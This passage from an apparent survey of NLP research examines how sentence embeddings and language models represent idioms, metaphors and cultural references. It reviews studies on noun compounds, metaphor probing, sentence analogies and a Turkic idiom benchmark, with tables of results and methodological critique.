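Another approach is to train the whole model on sentences with idioms. Team YNU-HPCC did this with a Sentence-BERT model and contrastive losses. *Enhancing Idiomatic Representation in Multiple Languages via an Adaptive Contrastive Triplet Loss* (He, Scarton and colleagues, 2024) develops the approach further on the same data and gives each idiom a single token.

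Their training examples are triplets. One sentence says that a trading app let "the small fry" get together, and its correct paraphrase has "the insignificant" instead. These two form a matching pair. The third sentence has an incorrect paraphrase such as "the little fry". Written in terms of similarity, with $a$ and $p$ for the matching pair, $n$ for the incorrect sentence and $m$ for a fixed margin, the loss is

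$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; \mathrm{sim}(a,n) - \mathrm{sim}(a,p) + m\bigr)$$

The loss is zero once the matching sentence is closer than the incorrect one by at least $m$. Sentences about unrelated subjects easily meet this condition, so the model learns nothing about idioms from them. The method therefore searches each batch for triplets that still violate a margin, and most of these come from versions of the same sentence.

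He, Scarton and colleagues argue that this loss leads to the SemEval condition $\mathrm{sim}(E,E_i) = \mathrm{sim}(E_c,E_i)$, because $E$ and $E_c$ each serve as $a$ with the same margin. The argument is incomplete because the loss only sets a minimum difference. With a margin of 0.3, the loss is zero when $\mathrm{sim}(E,E_c) = 0.9$, $\mathrm{sim}(E,E_i) = 0.6$ and $\mathrm{sim}(E_c,E_i) = 0.2$, even though the last two are far from equal. The loss guarantees the equality only if it also drives $\mathrm{sim}(E,E_c)$ towards 1.

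The best model trained this way substantially improved on the previous best results on the SemEval data, both on idioms alone and overall. This fits the evidence that training pairs are a large part of the problem. It is less clear whether such training teaches a model how idioms work or only the meanings of particular idioms. In their study of noun compounds, He and colleagues leave open whether a fine-tuned model can handle idioms it has not seen or must learn each one separately.

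### Eager beavers and impatient rodents

The noun-compound study by He and colleagues tested what the vectors respond to instead of meaning, which the SemEval scores don't show. It replaced a phrase in several ways and measured how far each replacement moved the vector. The study covers 280 English and 180 Portuguese compounds, with 32,200 sentences in all. For English, 421 people rated how literal the compounds are in their sentences. The ratings averaged 0.95 for the idiomatic group, 2.34 for the partly idiomatic group and 4.13 for the literal group.

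Each compound appears in three natural sentences and in neutral ones such as "This is an eager beaver." The researchers replaced it with

- a true synonym, such as "hardworking person" for "eager beaver";
- a word-by-word substitute made of a synonym for each word, such as "impatient rodent";
- one of its two words alone;
- a random two-word phrase of similar frequency.

The researchers tested nine models, all now old. Word2Vec and GloVe are static models from 2013 and 2014. ELMo, BERT, and multilingual versions of BERT, DistilBERT and Sentence-BERT date from 2018 and 2019. The newest are OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, from 2022, and the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2, from 2023. Only the OpenAI model and multilingual Sentence-BERT were trained to produce sentence embeddings, so the results mostly describe language models whose vectors the researchers averaged, rather than the embedding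 models that search systems use today.

The choice of replacement hardly affected the similarity between whole-sentence vectors. In natural English sentences, multilingual Sentence-BERT gave an average cosine of 0.974 for true synonyms, 0.977 for word-by-word substitutes and 0.968 for random phrases. The sentences averaged 23 words, and each pair shared more than 91% of its words. The simplified calculation predicts this dilution, and longer sentences gave higher similarities in every model.

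The researchers therefore also compared the phrase vectors of each compound and its replacement. OpenAI's service returns only one vector for a whole text, so they couldn't include its model here. Comparing phrase vectors excluded the shared words, but contrary to expectation, every model rated a compound as more similar to one of its own words than to its true synonym.

Two measures make the comparison more exact. Affinity is the difference between the similarities of two replacements, $P_1$ and $P_2$, to the original phrase $T$:

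$$\mathrm{Aff}(P_1, P_2 \mid T) = \mathrm{sim}(P_1, T) - \mathrm{sim}(P_2, T)$$

If $P_1$ is the true synonym and $P_2$ is the word-by-word substitute, Affinity should be clearly positive for "eager beaver". It should be near zero for a literal compound, because both replacements keep the compound's meaning.

Scaled Similarity is the correction for high scores described earlier, with the similarity of a random replacement $R$ as the zero point:

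$$\mathrm{Sim}_R(P \mid T) = \frac{\mathrm{sim}(P,T) - \mathrm{sim}(R,T)}{1 - \mathrm{sim}(R,T)}$$

If a synonym scores 0.90 and a random phrase scores 0.88, the Scaled Similarity is 0.02/0.12, or about 0.17, so the synonym's score is only a little better than chance. A perfect synonym would have a Scaled Similarity of 1, and a negative value means the random phrase was closer than the synonym.

The table gives averages for phrase vectors in natural English sentences. The column "Affinity and literalness" gives the Spearman correlation between Affinity and human ratings of literalness. This correlation should be negative, because the true synonym's lead should be largest for the most idiomatic compounds.

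| Model | Affinity | Affinity and literalness | Scaled Similarity, true synonym | Scaled Similarity, word-by-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| GloVe | −0.01 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| ELMo | −0.02 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Multilingual Sentence-BERT | −0.04 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.00 | 0.55 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
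| Multilingual DistilBERT | 0.00 | 0.51 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| LLaMA2 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

On average, the models scored "hardworking person" almost no higher than "impatient rodent". The correlations are all positive, so the true synonym tended to do better when the compound was more literal. In BERT, the compounds with the highest Affinity were literal ones, led by "video game" and "parking lot". The highest-ranked idiomatic compound, "box office", came 53rd. Seven of the ten lowest were idiomatic, and "grey matter" came last.

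Some of this trend comes from the test itself. Literal compounds are more likely to have a synonym that repeats one of their words, and a repeated word raises the similarity. When the researchers removed these cases, the correlation for LLaMA2 was no longer significant, and the correlations for the other seven models fell from 0.51–0.58 to 0.32–0.48.

He and colleagues conclude that no model was clearly better than the rest, but LLaMA2 appears to differ somewhat in their figures. It was the only model with a higher average Scaled Similarity for true synonyms than for word-by-word substitutes. In multilingual Sentence-BERT, "grey matter" had a similarity of 0.27 to "brain" and 0.59 to "silvery material". In LLaMA2, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69, so the true synonym correctly scored higher. Even in LLaMA2, however, the Scaled Similarity of "eager beaver" and its true synonym was only 0.15,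 compared with 0.84 for the literal pair "economic aid" and "financial assistance".

The OpenAI model, for which only whole-sentence vectors were available, also showed a partly correct pattern. Replacing a compound with one of its words, or with a word-by-word substitute, should preserve more of the meaning when the compound is literal. Only the OpenAI model's similarities rose with literalness for both replacements in both languages, in both natural and neutral sentences. But its similarities for true synonyms also rose with literalness (correlations of 0.41 to 0.54), when they should have been equally high for all compounds.

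### Whether an informative sentence helps

A natural sentence about someone who "left work late" contains clues that "eager beaver" refers to a person, while "This is an eager beaver" contains almost none. If attention used these clues, true synonyms should score clearly higher in the natural sentences than in the bare ones.

True synonyms scored higher in English in all six models that use context, but usually not by much. Their average Scaled Similarity rose from 0.17 to 0.19 in multilingual Sentence-BERT and from 0.10 to 0.19 in LLaMA2. The largest rise was in BERT, from −0.17 to 0.08. Word-by-word substitutes also scored higher in most of these models, which suggests that the sentence made the phrase vectors more alike in general. The average Affinity, which cancels out such a general rise, changed by less than 0.02 in every model.

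The clues were in the input, so missing context can't explain these failures. Dominant dimensions don't seem to explain them either. In a preliminary check, He and colleagues rescaled those dimensions using Timkey and van Schijndel's method and recalculated the similarities for true synonyms. Most correlations between the new and old similarities were above 0.85, and the lowest was 0.65, for LLaMA2 in neutral English sentences.

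### What a probe can find

A vector can show that a phrase is figurative without showing what it means. In *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things*, Klubička, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2023) tested for the simpler of the two, whether a phrase is figurative. They took 1,205 sentences that used phrases such as "blow the whistle" and "hit the road" either literally or idiomatically, and averaged the word vectors of each sentence. They then trained a small neural network on 21 phrases to tell the two uses apart and tested it on seven others.

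The probe reached an AUC of 0.84 with BERT vectors, where 0.5 is guessing. Some information about literal and figurative use therefore remains after averaging, and it isn't tied to particular idioms. With GloVe vectors, the probe reached 0.75. GloVe gives "whistle" the same vector in both uses, so most of that result must come from the surrounding words, since a sentence about a referee differs in topic from one about a corrupt official. BERT's higher score suggests its vectors contain something more, but a good part of its success may come from the same clues.

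A probe that recognises figurative use doesn't show that the vector contains the figurative meaning. The SemEval task is different, because it requires the vector for "guinea pig" to move towards "test subject". The noun-compound study compares phrases only by cosine similarity, so it can't show whether the idiom's meaning is absent from its models' vectors or present with too little weight.

Two newer tests on other data suggest that embeddings now capture some idiomatic meaning, though not reliably. In *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), language models were given an idiom in one language and had to produce a matching one in another. Human annotators judged 86 of the answers, and embedding similarity ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 77% of the time. With so few examples, the true figure could be anywhere from about 67% to 86%. *IdiomX A Multilingual Benchmark for Idiom Understanding, Retrieval,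 and Interpretation* (2026) tests whether a system can find the right idiom in a fixed list. A reranker trained for the task did best, and embeddings alone were not enough for high performance. The retrieval test by Golan Hashiloni and colleagues, discussed with larger models below, compares current embedding models more directly.

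## Metaphor: what the vectors record and what they lose

A model can learn idioms one at a time, because each has a settled meaning that recurs in many texts. But a new metaphor has no settled meaning, so the model has to derive one from what it has stored about the two things the metaphor connects.

### Carrying relations from one domain to another

Linguists describe metaphor as a mapping between two domains, or areas of experience. *Metaphors in Pre-Trained Language Models* (Aghazadeh, Fayyaz and Yaghoobzadeh, 2022) gives the example "We won the argument". The sentence is about an argument, the target domain, but it takes the word "won" from war, the source domain. The mapping pairs the speakers with armies and persuasion with victory. It leaves out most of what people know about war, such as uniforms and supply lines.

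*Re-Representing Metaphor* (McGregor, Agres and colleagues, 2019) summarises one psychological account, which divides understanding a metaphor into two steps. A reader of "This classroom is a zoo" first aligns relations that the two places share, such as a few adults in charge of many restless creatures. The reader then carries a further inference from the zoo to the classroom, for example that the noise is constant. The second step has a direction, so "This zoo is a classroom" would mean something else, perhaps that visitors learn a lot there.

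The cosine similarity of "classroom" and "zoo" is the same in either order, and a single number can't show which features correspond or which ones the speaker selected. As McGregor and colleagues point out, calling someone a fox suggests cunning in one context and good looks in another.

The distance between two sentence vectors can still reflect the result of a metaphorical mapping. If a model's layers have encoded the metaphor's meaning, which they must do before pooling, its vector for "This classroom is a zoo" should lie near its vector for "The pupils are out of control".

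### Relations as directions between vectors

Geometry does offer one way to express a relation, as the step from one vector to another. If $a$ is to $b$ as $c$ is to $d$, the step from $a$ to $b$ might equal the step from $c$ to $d$. The vector of $d$ would then be

$$E(d) \approx E(c) + E(b) - E(a)$$

where $E$ gives a sentence's embedding. A program computes the right-hand side and retrieves the candidate with the highest cosine similarity to it.

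Blain-Montesano and Langlais (2024), in *Testing proportional sentence analogies on SATS*, tried this on 78,400 analogies. They collected 50 sentence pairs for each of 32 relations and formed analogies by combining two pairs with the same relation. Some relations are grammatical, such as active to passive. Others link capitals to countries, causes to effects, or something done at home to its equivalent elsewhere, such as cutting one's own hair and going to a barber.

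The results depended heavily on which sentences the program could choose from. The easiest version left out the three given sentences, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Harder versions included them, added 41,356 garbled copies of the sentences in the collection, or did both. The table shows the share of correct answers for a Sentence-BERT model, for RoBERTa (a language model not trained to produce sentence embeddings) and for fastText (static word vectors).

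| Candidates | Sentence-BERT | RoBERTa | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the given sentences | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| With garbled copies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| With the given sentences | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| With both | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The garbled copies make the test harsh, but the given sentences are ordinary candidates, and adding them alone reduced Sentence-BERT's score from 0.82 to 0.07. One analogy pairs Gene Simmons with his band, Kiss, so the guitarist Brad Delson should be paired with Linkin Park. When the candidates included the given sentences, the program returned the sentence about Delson instead.

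A small calculation shows why this happens. Suppose the vector of $c$ has length 1, and the steps from $a$ to $b$ and from $c$ to $d$ both have length 0.5 and are at right angles to $c$. If the two steps are unrelated, meaning at right angles to each other, the predicted vector has a cosine of 0.89 with $c$ and 0.80 with $d$. The right answer, $d$, scores higher than $c$ only when the cosine between the two steps exceeds 0.47. But if the tester removes $c$ from the candidates, $d$ can win even with unrelated steps, because it lies close to $c$.

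Many of the successes in the easiest version probably happened this way. Blain-Montesano and Langlais found that, for grammatical and word-level relations, the nearest neighbour of a pair's first sentence was the second sentence more than 80% of the time in most models. In the hardest version, accuracy was around 20% or higher for these relations, depending on the model, and close to zero for relations of meaning or world knowledge.

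They also measured whether the steps for one relation point in similar directions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For relations of meaning, such as cause and effect, every model scored between 0.58 and 0.67. Sentence-BERT scored 0.82 for relations of world knowledge, so its vectors contained some information about those relations that the arithmetic did not use.

None of the 32 relations is a metaphor, so this evidence is indirect. Metaphors should be harder to solve than these analogies, because the reader gets no example pair that shows the relation. Some language models that generate written answers also struggled with the analogies. Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, produced the exact expected sentence only 2% of the time, although exact matching is a strict test when several answers would be acceptable.

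### What probes find, layer by layer

Aghazadeh and colleagues trained probes to decide from a marked word's vector whether the word is metaphorical. They used the 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA and four English datasets, each with equal numbers of metaphorical and literal examples. As a baseline, they ran the same probe on an untrained BERT with random parameters, where the probe can use only telltale words and other patterns in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

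| Dataset | Random BERT | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCC (web and news text) | 74.9 | 88.3 | 88.1 | 89.3 |
| VUA, all content words | 65.9 | 80.3 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| VUA, verbs only | 66.0 | 78.3 | 78.9 | 80.0 |
| TroFi (51 verbs) | 67.3 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 68.1 |

On three datasets, the trained models scored 12 to 17 points higher than the random one, so their vectors record something about metaphor. On TroFi, the difference was about one point. The random model scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, which means a probe's raw accuracy overstates what a language model has learned.

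To compare layers, the researchers used a measure that also takes into account how easily a probe can extract the information. Sending someone the correct labels for a balanced dataset takes one bit per example. If both sides have the vectors, they can train the same probe as they go and send only what it fails to predict. The measure, called compression, is the original number of bits divided by the number still needed:

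$$\text{compression} = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\text{bits needed with the vectors}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples and $K$ is the number of labels, which is two. Vectors that don't help predict the labels score 1. ELECTRA reached 2.05 on LCC, so its vectors roughly halved the length of the message. The best score on TroFi was 1.09.

The best layer for detecting metaphor was the fourth, fifth or sixth in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that detection depends on a contrast between the word's basic domain and the domain of its sentence. Separate probes supported this explanation. The source domain was easiest to read in layers 2 to 6, while information about the target domain generally increased with depth, so both would be available in the middle layers. Embedding models usually pool the last layer, where the source domain is harder to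 read.

The probes transferred well between languages but poorly between datasets. With XLM-R, a multilingual model, and training sets of equal size, a probe trained on English LCC data scored 82% on the English LCC test. Probes trained on the Spanish, Persian or Russian LCC data scored 77% to 78% on the same test, while those trained on the other English datasets scored 61% to 69%. The LCC datasets share annotation rules and cover similar subjects, whereas the other datasets differ in their rules, sentence lengths and the kinds of word they cover. Much of what a probe learns is therefore specific to one team's definition of metaphor or choice of texts.

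### Distance inside a metaphorical phrase

If metaphor joins words from distant domains, the distance between the words might be enough to detect it without a probe. *In search of semantic distance* (Brglez and Vintar, 2025) tested this in Slovene by measuring the cosine similarity between the two main words of a phrase. Brglez and Vintar expected "clouds" and "doubt" to be further apart than "clouds" and "methane".

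The researchers first tested 14 models on 48 handmade phrases. Static vectors and contextual models trained only on Slovene gave literal pairs reliably higher similarities. The multilingual models, including three from OpenAI, showed no difference that met the threshold for further testing. The researchers suspect that multilingual tokenizers cut Slovene words into pieces too small to carry much meaning. The result doesn't establish that the multilingual models lack the information, because a test with 48 phrases can detect only a fairly large effect, and OpenAI's largest model came close to the threshold. The researchers also left the multilingual models out of the larger test.

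The larger test used 2,658 phrases from a corpus, half of them metaphorical. The two words in a literal phrase again had closer vectors on average, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The largest difference was about 0.43 standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, a random literal phrase would score higher than a random metaphorical one only 62% of the time. The best contextual model did no better than the best static vectors. In SloBERTa, a Slovene model of the BERT type, the difference was clearest in the lowest layers. For adjective-noun phrases, it sometimes reversed near the top layers, where each word's vector carries more information about the neighbouring word.

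Brglez and Vintar then examined the pairs with the highest and lowest similarities and found several influences that have little to do with metaphor:

- Words that often occur together tended to be closer, so the familiar metaphor "achieving a goal" was near the top and "nose for future needs" near the bottom.
- One of the most similar pairs came from a heading printed entirely in capitals, while pairs in which only one word had a capital were more common at the bottom.
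- Words far apart in the sentence tended to have less similar vectors, and so did words that the grammar software had paired by mistake.

Some of the overlap also comes from the labels. One person annotated the corpus, and among the pairs labelled literal that had the lowest similarity, 30 contained a word that could be metaphorical, including "loyal to the film". Better labels might therefore show a larger difference.

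Even a large difference would show only that two words clash. "Clouds of doubt" and "mountain of data" both contain a clash, but their meanings are unrelated.

### Conventional and novel metaphors

The effect of familiarity fits a psychological theory, described by McGregor and colleagues, that people understand conventional metaphors by putting the subject in a known category and novel ones by comparing the two domains. "Prices climbed" appears thousands of times in a language model's training data, so the model can treat "climbed" as a word with two senses and pick one without comparing the domains.

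Systems trained to detect metaphors seem to rely on known senses. *An analysis of language models for metaphor recognition* (Neidlein, Wiesenbach and Markert, 2020) compared detection results with human ratings of how novel each metaphor was. A BERT model trained for the task found over 70% of the 2,876 more conventional metaphors but just under 60% of the 828 more novel ones. People usually notice novel metaphors more easily than conventional ones.

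The same model did worse on words that were missing from its training data. Its F1 score, which combines the share of metaphors found with the share of its "metaphor" labels that are correct, was 77.5 overall and 53.5 for unseen words. A simple lexical baseline, which calls a word metaphorical if most of its training examples were, scored 53.2 overall. But this baseline can't find any metaphors among unseen words, so BERT had learned more than which words were usually metaphorical in training. Neidlein and colleagues found that the models did better on an unseen word if the training data included a synonym or another form of it, such as "attacked" for "bashed". Novel metaphors probably use rarer words, so the effects of novelty and rarity are hard to separate.

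Pedinotti, Di Palma and colleagues (2021), in *A howling success or a working sea?*, tested how BERT handles metaphors without training for the task. They collected 47 conventional and 53 creative metaphors and matched each with a literal sentence and a nonsensical one. They matched "I could almost taste victory", for example, with "I can taste ginger in this cake" and "I could almost wash victory". They then hid each word in turn and added up the log probabilities BERT gave the hidden words. Creative metaphors averaged −4.1, significantly higher than nonsense at −4.96. Literal sentences (−3.01) and conventional metaphors (−3.62) scored higher still, in the same order as human ratings of how meaningful the sentences were. The difference between literal sentences and conventional metaphors was not significant.

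BERT therefore distinguishes apt new metaphors from nonsense better than chance. It may do this through word associations. Pedinotti and colleagues suggest that "The sea whispered on the sand" benefits from more common phrases such as "whispering wind". These scores measure how well BERT predicts words, so they are weak evidence of where it places a sentence's vector.

To test the vectors in their other experiment, the researchers chose two sets of words for each metaphor, one related to its intended meaning and one to its literal meaning. For "A smile is an ambassador", the intended-meaning words were "message", "confident" and "express", and the literal-meaning words were "official", "embassy" and "envoy". They then added up the sentence's token vectors, which gives the same cosines as averaging them, and checked which set was closer to the sum.

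The intended meaning was closer for 63 of the 100 metaphors in the best layer of the larger BERT model, compared with 61 for the smaller BERT and 47 for GloVe. With 100 examples, 63% is compatible with a true rate from about 53% to 72%, and picking the best of 24 layers inflates the result somewhat. The average similarities were also close, at 0.58 and 0.56.

The surrounding words may account for part of this success. In "The flowers nodded in the wind", the intended set was "movement", "wave" and "sway", and "wind" is related to all three however the model represents "nodded". When the researchers used only the vectors of the metaphorical words, each BERT model placed the intended meaning closer in at most half of the cases, and GloVe did so in only 13%. The noun-compound study found that the phrase vectors of idioms also tended towards the literal meaning.

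Scores were higher for conventional metaphors than for creative ones in this word-level version, but with whole sentences the difference disappeared in the upper layers. Pedinotti and colleagues suggest that a word's own vector includes its conventional metaphorical senses, while a creative metaphor needs information from the whole sentence. Results for individual sentences were mixed, with the best layer getting "Laughter is the mind sneezing" right and "Lawyers are real sharks" wrong.

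### Literal, metaphorical and hybrid sentences

*MetFuse* (Ghosh and Jiang, 2026) introduces a newer dataset that pairs each literal sentence with three figurative versions, so they can be compared directly. A language model rewrote the sentences using metonymy, metaphor or both, and annotators selected 1,000 sets in which all three versions worked. Metonymy refers to something by naming something associated with it, so "The researchers formed a rational statement of his question" becomes "The laboratory formed a rational statement of his question". The metaphorical version has "the researchers sculpted", and the hybrid has "the laboratory sculpted".

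Ghosh and Jiang used a Sentence-BERT type of model to measure the cosine similarity between the literal sentences and their rewrites in a sample of 250. People also rated how well the rewrites kept the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column shows the cosine for the sentence about the researchers, which has nine different words, using the simplified calculation from the guinea pig example.

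| Version | Cosine to literal sentence | Human rating of meaning | Cosine from shared words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metonymy | 0.84 | 3.51 | 0.89 |
| Metaphor | 0.82 | 3.10 | 0.89 |
| Hybrid | 0.70 | 2.74 | 0.78 |

The embeddings put the three versions in the same order as the human raters, which could reflect either sensitivity to meaning or simple word overlap. Counting shared words also puts the hybrid last, because it replaces two words where the others replace one. The metaphorical versions often rearrange the sentence as well, which could explain why they score slightly below metonymy. To separate the two explanations, the dataset would need a fourth rewrite that changes a single word and ruins the meaning, such as "The researchers burned a rational statement of his question". If that also scored 0.82, the cosine would give no evidence about whether the model had captured the meaning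 of "sculpted".

There is slight evidence that context influences the token vectors. In Llama-3.1-70B, the vectors of metonymic nouns, such as "laboratory" for "researchers", had an average similarity of 0.578 to those of the nouns they replaced. The average rose to 0.596 when the sentence also had a metaphorical verb. It rose in the three other models too, though by only 0.002 in BERT. Ghosh and Jiang argue that a verb like "butchered" calls for a human subject and so moves "newsroom" closer to "reporters". Human raters also found the metonymy slightly more explicit in sentences with a metaphorical verb.

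### From a successful probe to a sentence embedding

The probing results do not establish that sentence embeddings represent metaphor. Aghazadeh and colleagues gave their probes the vector of one word whose position was known, while a sentence embedding mixes that word with all the others. The probes worked best on middle layers, but embeddings usually come from the last. The researchers tested language models that had not been through contrastive training, which may strengthen or weaken the information about metaphor. Like the idiom probe by Klubička and colleagues, these probes detected figurative use but not its meaning.

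Pooling may be the smallest of these problems, since the idiom probe succeeded on averaged vectors. To show the same for metaphor, researchers would have to train a probe on the finished vectors of an embedding model, test it on words and datasets it had not seen, and show that it beats a lexical baseline on the same sentences. Success would show that the embedding records the presence of a metaphor. Whether texts then group by literal and metaphorical use depends on how much weight that information has in the vector, which the section on clustering discusses.

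Showing that the embedding represents a metaphor's meaning requires a different test. "Her lawyer is a shark" should be closer to "Her lawyer is a bully" than to "Her lawyer is a fish". Both alternatives share four of the five words with the original, so word overlap favors neither. A convincing test would contain many such triples, with novel metaphors as well as familiar ones.

If cosine similarity failed on these sentences, a probe trained on other metaphors could test whether the vectors contain the meaning but give it too little weight. A language model given the sentences together could test whether the words alone are enough to recover the meaning. The sentence-level experiment by Pedinotti and colleagues comes closest to this design, but it compared sentences with sets of words and used a BERT model that had not been trained to produce sentence embeddings.

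### A new space for each phrase

Some researchers have questioned whether one fixed space is suitable for metaphor. McGregor and colleagues mention an earlier method that represents an adjective as a matrix. Multiplying the vector for "child" by the matrix for "brilliant" moves it towards "intelligent" and away from "glowing", but the result stays in the same fixed space. McGregor and colleagues instead build a new space for every phrase.

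They started from English Wikipedia and made a table with a row for each of 200,000 words and a column for each of about 9 million words that occur near them. Each cell records how much more often word $w$ appears within two words of $c$ than chance would predict:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log_2\!\left(\frac{f(w,c)\,W}{f(w)\,(f(c)+a)} + 1\right)$$

Here $f$ counts occurrences, $W$ is the total number of word occurrences, and $a$, set to 10,000, keeps very rare words from dominating. For each phrase, the method keeps only 200 columns that score highly for the phrase's words. For "brilliant diamond", the top columns include "carat", "emerald" and "necklace". For "brilliant child", they include "prodigy" and "precocious", but also "destiny's", because Wikipedia quotes critics who called the group Destiny's Child brilliant.

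The choice of columns depends on how the method combines the two words' scores. With an ordinary average, a column that scores 9 for one word and 1 for the other gets 5, so it ranks above a column that scores 4 for both. With the geometric mean, the square root of the product, the first column gets 3 and the second gets 4, so the column that both words share ranks higher. The researchers tried both averages, along with a version that selects the best columns for each word separately.

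They then measured distances and angles in each small space and trained a statistical model on them to predict human ratings of verb phrases such as "cut pollution". These measurements predicted the ratings better than a leading static model did. The method is suitable for novel metaphors because the two words need not appear together in the corpus, as long as they share some neighbours. But it predicted only how metaphorical, meaningful and familiar a phrase seems to people, which again does not establish what the phrase means.

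The approach also gives up the main advantage of sentence embeddings, which is that a search system can compute its document vectors in advance. The 200 columns for "cut pollution" differ from those for another phrase, so the positions of two phrases in their own spaces are not comparable. The right space for a document would depend on what it was being compared with.

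## Cultural reference: meaning that depends on shared knowledge

A reader who has never heard a classroom called a zoo can work out the metaphor from general knowledge of classrooms and zoos. But many cultural references require the reader to already know a particular saying, text or code, and an embedding model has to have learned it in training.

### Three ways to miss a reference

The Turkish saying "Pear, ripen and fall into my mouth" mocks people who want results without effort. If a model was trained on very little Turkish, its training data may not include this saying, and it will probably place the saying near other remarks about fruit because it has the words but lacks the knowledge needed to interpret them. This problem is most likely in small languages and low-status varieties, since, as Sun and colleagues note, high-status language dominates the text that models train on.

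A reference may also appear many times in a model's training data without the model learning to embed it near phrases with the same meaning. The Danish author Karen Blixen writes of "the worm that never dies", a biblical image of endless punishment. Pretraining data contain many copies of the Bible, so a language model can probably continue the verse. But few of the usual contrastive training pairs would train a model to place Blixen's phrase near "endless torment".

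Finally, the same words can mean different things to different groups. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) quotes a social media post that calls for an end to "dual citizens" serving in US government. Many readers see a remark about citizenship law, while others recognise an antisemitic claim about the loyalty of American Jews. A phrase that carries a second meaning for some readers is called a *dog whistle*. Even if a model has learned both meanings, the post alone doesn't show which one the writer intended, and the model gives the post one vector for all readers. Smaller signals of group membership raise the same problem. Sun and colleagues mention the particle "lah" in Singapore English, and note that a form can signal friendliness in one setting and carry a stigma in another.

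More training text could help a model with the saying, and different training pairs could help with the biblical image. To interpret the dog whistle, a model needs information about the speaker or the audience. Published tests rarely separate these problems, and there is little direct evidence on embeddings. For example, tests on proverbs and Moroccan Arabic figures of speech mostly concern models that generate text (see the section on larger models).

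### Idioms in five Turkic languages

Aslantaş and Güngör (2026), in *A Unified Turkic Idiom Understanding Benchmark*, tested nine embedding models on idioms in Turkish, Azerbaijani, Turkmen, Gagauz and Uzbek. Their lexicon has 3,469 entries with distinct definitions. Nearly all entries have a Turkish idiom and 3,206 have an Azerbaijani one, but only 1,134 have a Turkmen one, 280 an Uzbek one and 140 a Gagauz one.

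The benchmark has three retrieval tasks:

- from a Turkish idiom to the matching idiom in another language;
- from an idiom to its definition in the same language;
- from a Turkish idiom to its definition in another language.

The researchers measured performance with nDCG. When a query has one correct answer, a model scores 0.63 for ranking it second and 0.29 for ranking it tenth. They fine-tuned the models on idioms paired with definitions, using 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing. They kept all versions of an idiom in the same split, so no test idiom appeared in the fine-tuning data.

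The table gives the results for finding a definition in the same language, averaged over the five languages. For this test, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each language.

| Model | Earlier training | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish-E5 | Sentence embeddings, adapted to Turkish | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Multilingual-E5 | Sentence embeddings, many languages | 0.33 | 0.46 |
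| MPNet | Sentence embeddings, many languages | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| BERTurk | Turkish text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Multilingual BERT | Text in many languages | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| DistilBERT-tr | Turkish text | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| XLM-R | Text in many languages | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| ELECTRA-tr | Turkish text | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| ConvBERT-tr | Turkish text | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The four models trained only on Turkish text gained almost nothing or got worse, so exposure to a language does not by itself bring idioms close to their definitions. Only the three models with earlier embedding training improved a lot. But the researchers fine-tuned those three with a contrastive loss and the other six with a simpler loss based on cosine similarity, which may explain part of the difference.

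Models did much better at matching idioms with idioms. Before fine-tuning, both E5 models averaged 0.69 across the four other languages, MPNet 0.48, XLM-R 0.35 and BERTurk 0.30. Fine-tuning on Turkish idioms and definitions raised Turkish-E5 to 0.75 and MPNet to 0.63, but Multilingual-E5 fell to 0.67.

Shared vocabulary probably explains much of this. The languages are closely related, and an idiom shared by two of them often contains nearly the same words in both, while a definition usually avoids those words. Multilingual BERT, which was not trained to produce embeddings, scored 0.51 on matching idioms and only 0.20 on finding definitions. The benchmark does not include a lexical baseline, which would show how well word matching alone performs.

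Finding a definition in another language was also hard. Turkish-E5 scored 0.43 and MPNet 0.31. Fine-tuning on Turkish alone raised these scores to 0.57 and 0.42. Fine-tuning on Turkish idioms with definitions in the other languages helped less, giving 0.54 and 0.37.

Language models produced much of this material, which weakens the conclusions. A linguist matched the idioms of four languages by hand, but GPT-4.1 wrote the definitions and example sentences, and GPT-5.1 screened them. The scores therefore measure agreement with GPT-4.1's description of each idiom, which may be wrong more often in Gagauz or Turkmen than in Turkish. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from patterns in GPT-4.1's phrasing. GPT-4.1 rated 92.8% of the definitions within a language as high quality, but it was largely grading its own output. Across languages it gave that rating to only 70%, so some of the "correct"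 answers may be poor matches.

The researchers matched Uzbek idioms to those in the other languages by embedding the idioms' definitions and comparing them by cosine similarity. A tested model can therefore be scored as correct for giving the same answer as the embedding model used for matching, even when both are wrong. Uzbek makes up a quarter of the average in both cross-lingual tasks.

Gagauz has the same weight, although only 60 of its idioms have definitions, which leaves about 12 for testing. If those 12 were the only candidates, a random ranking would score about 0.4. Differences between models are therefore more informative than the absolute scores, and the results for Gagauz and Uzbek are weak evidence on their own.

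Aslantaş and Güngör also tested whether models can find an idiom within a sentence. This task uses token vectors, since the model labels each token as inside or outside an idiom. After training on Turkish, the best model reached an F1 of 0.88 on Turkish. Without examples from the other four languages, the models averaged between 0.25 and 0.66 on them. Turkish-E5 was the best, and examples from each language raised its scores further:

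| Language | Without examples | Best result with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Turkmen | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Gagauz | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Uzbek | 0.56 | 1.00 |

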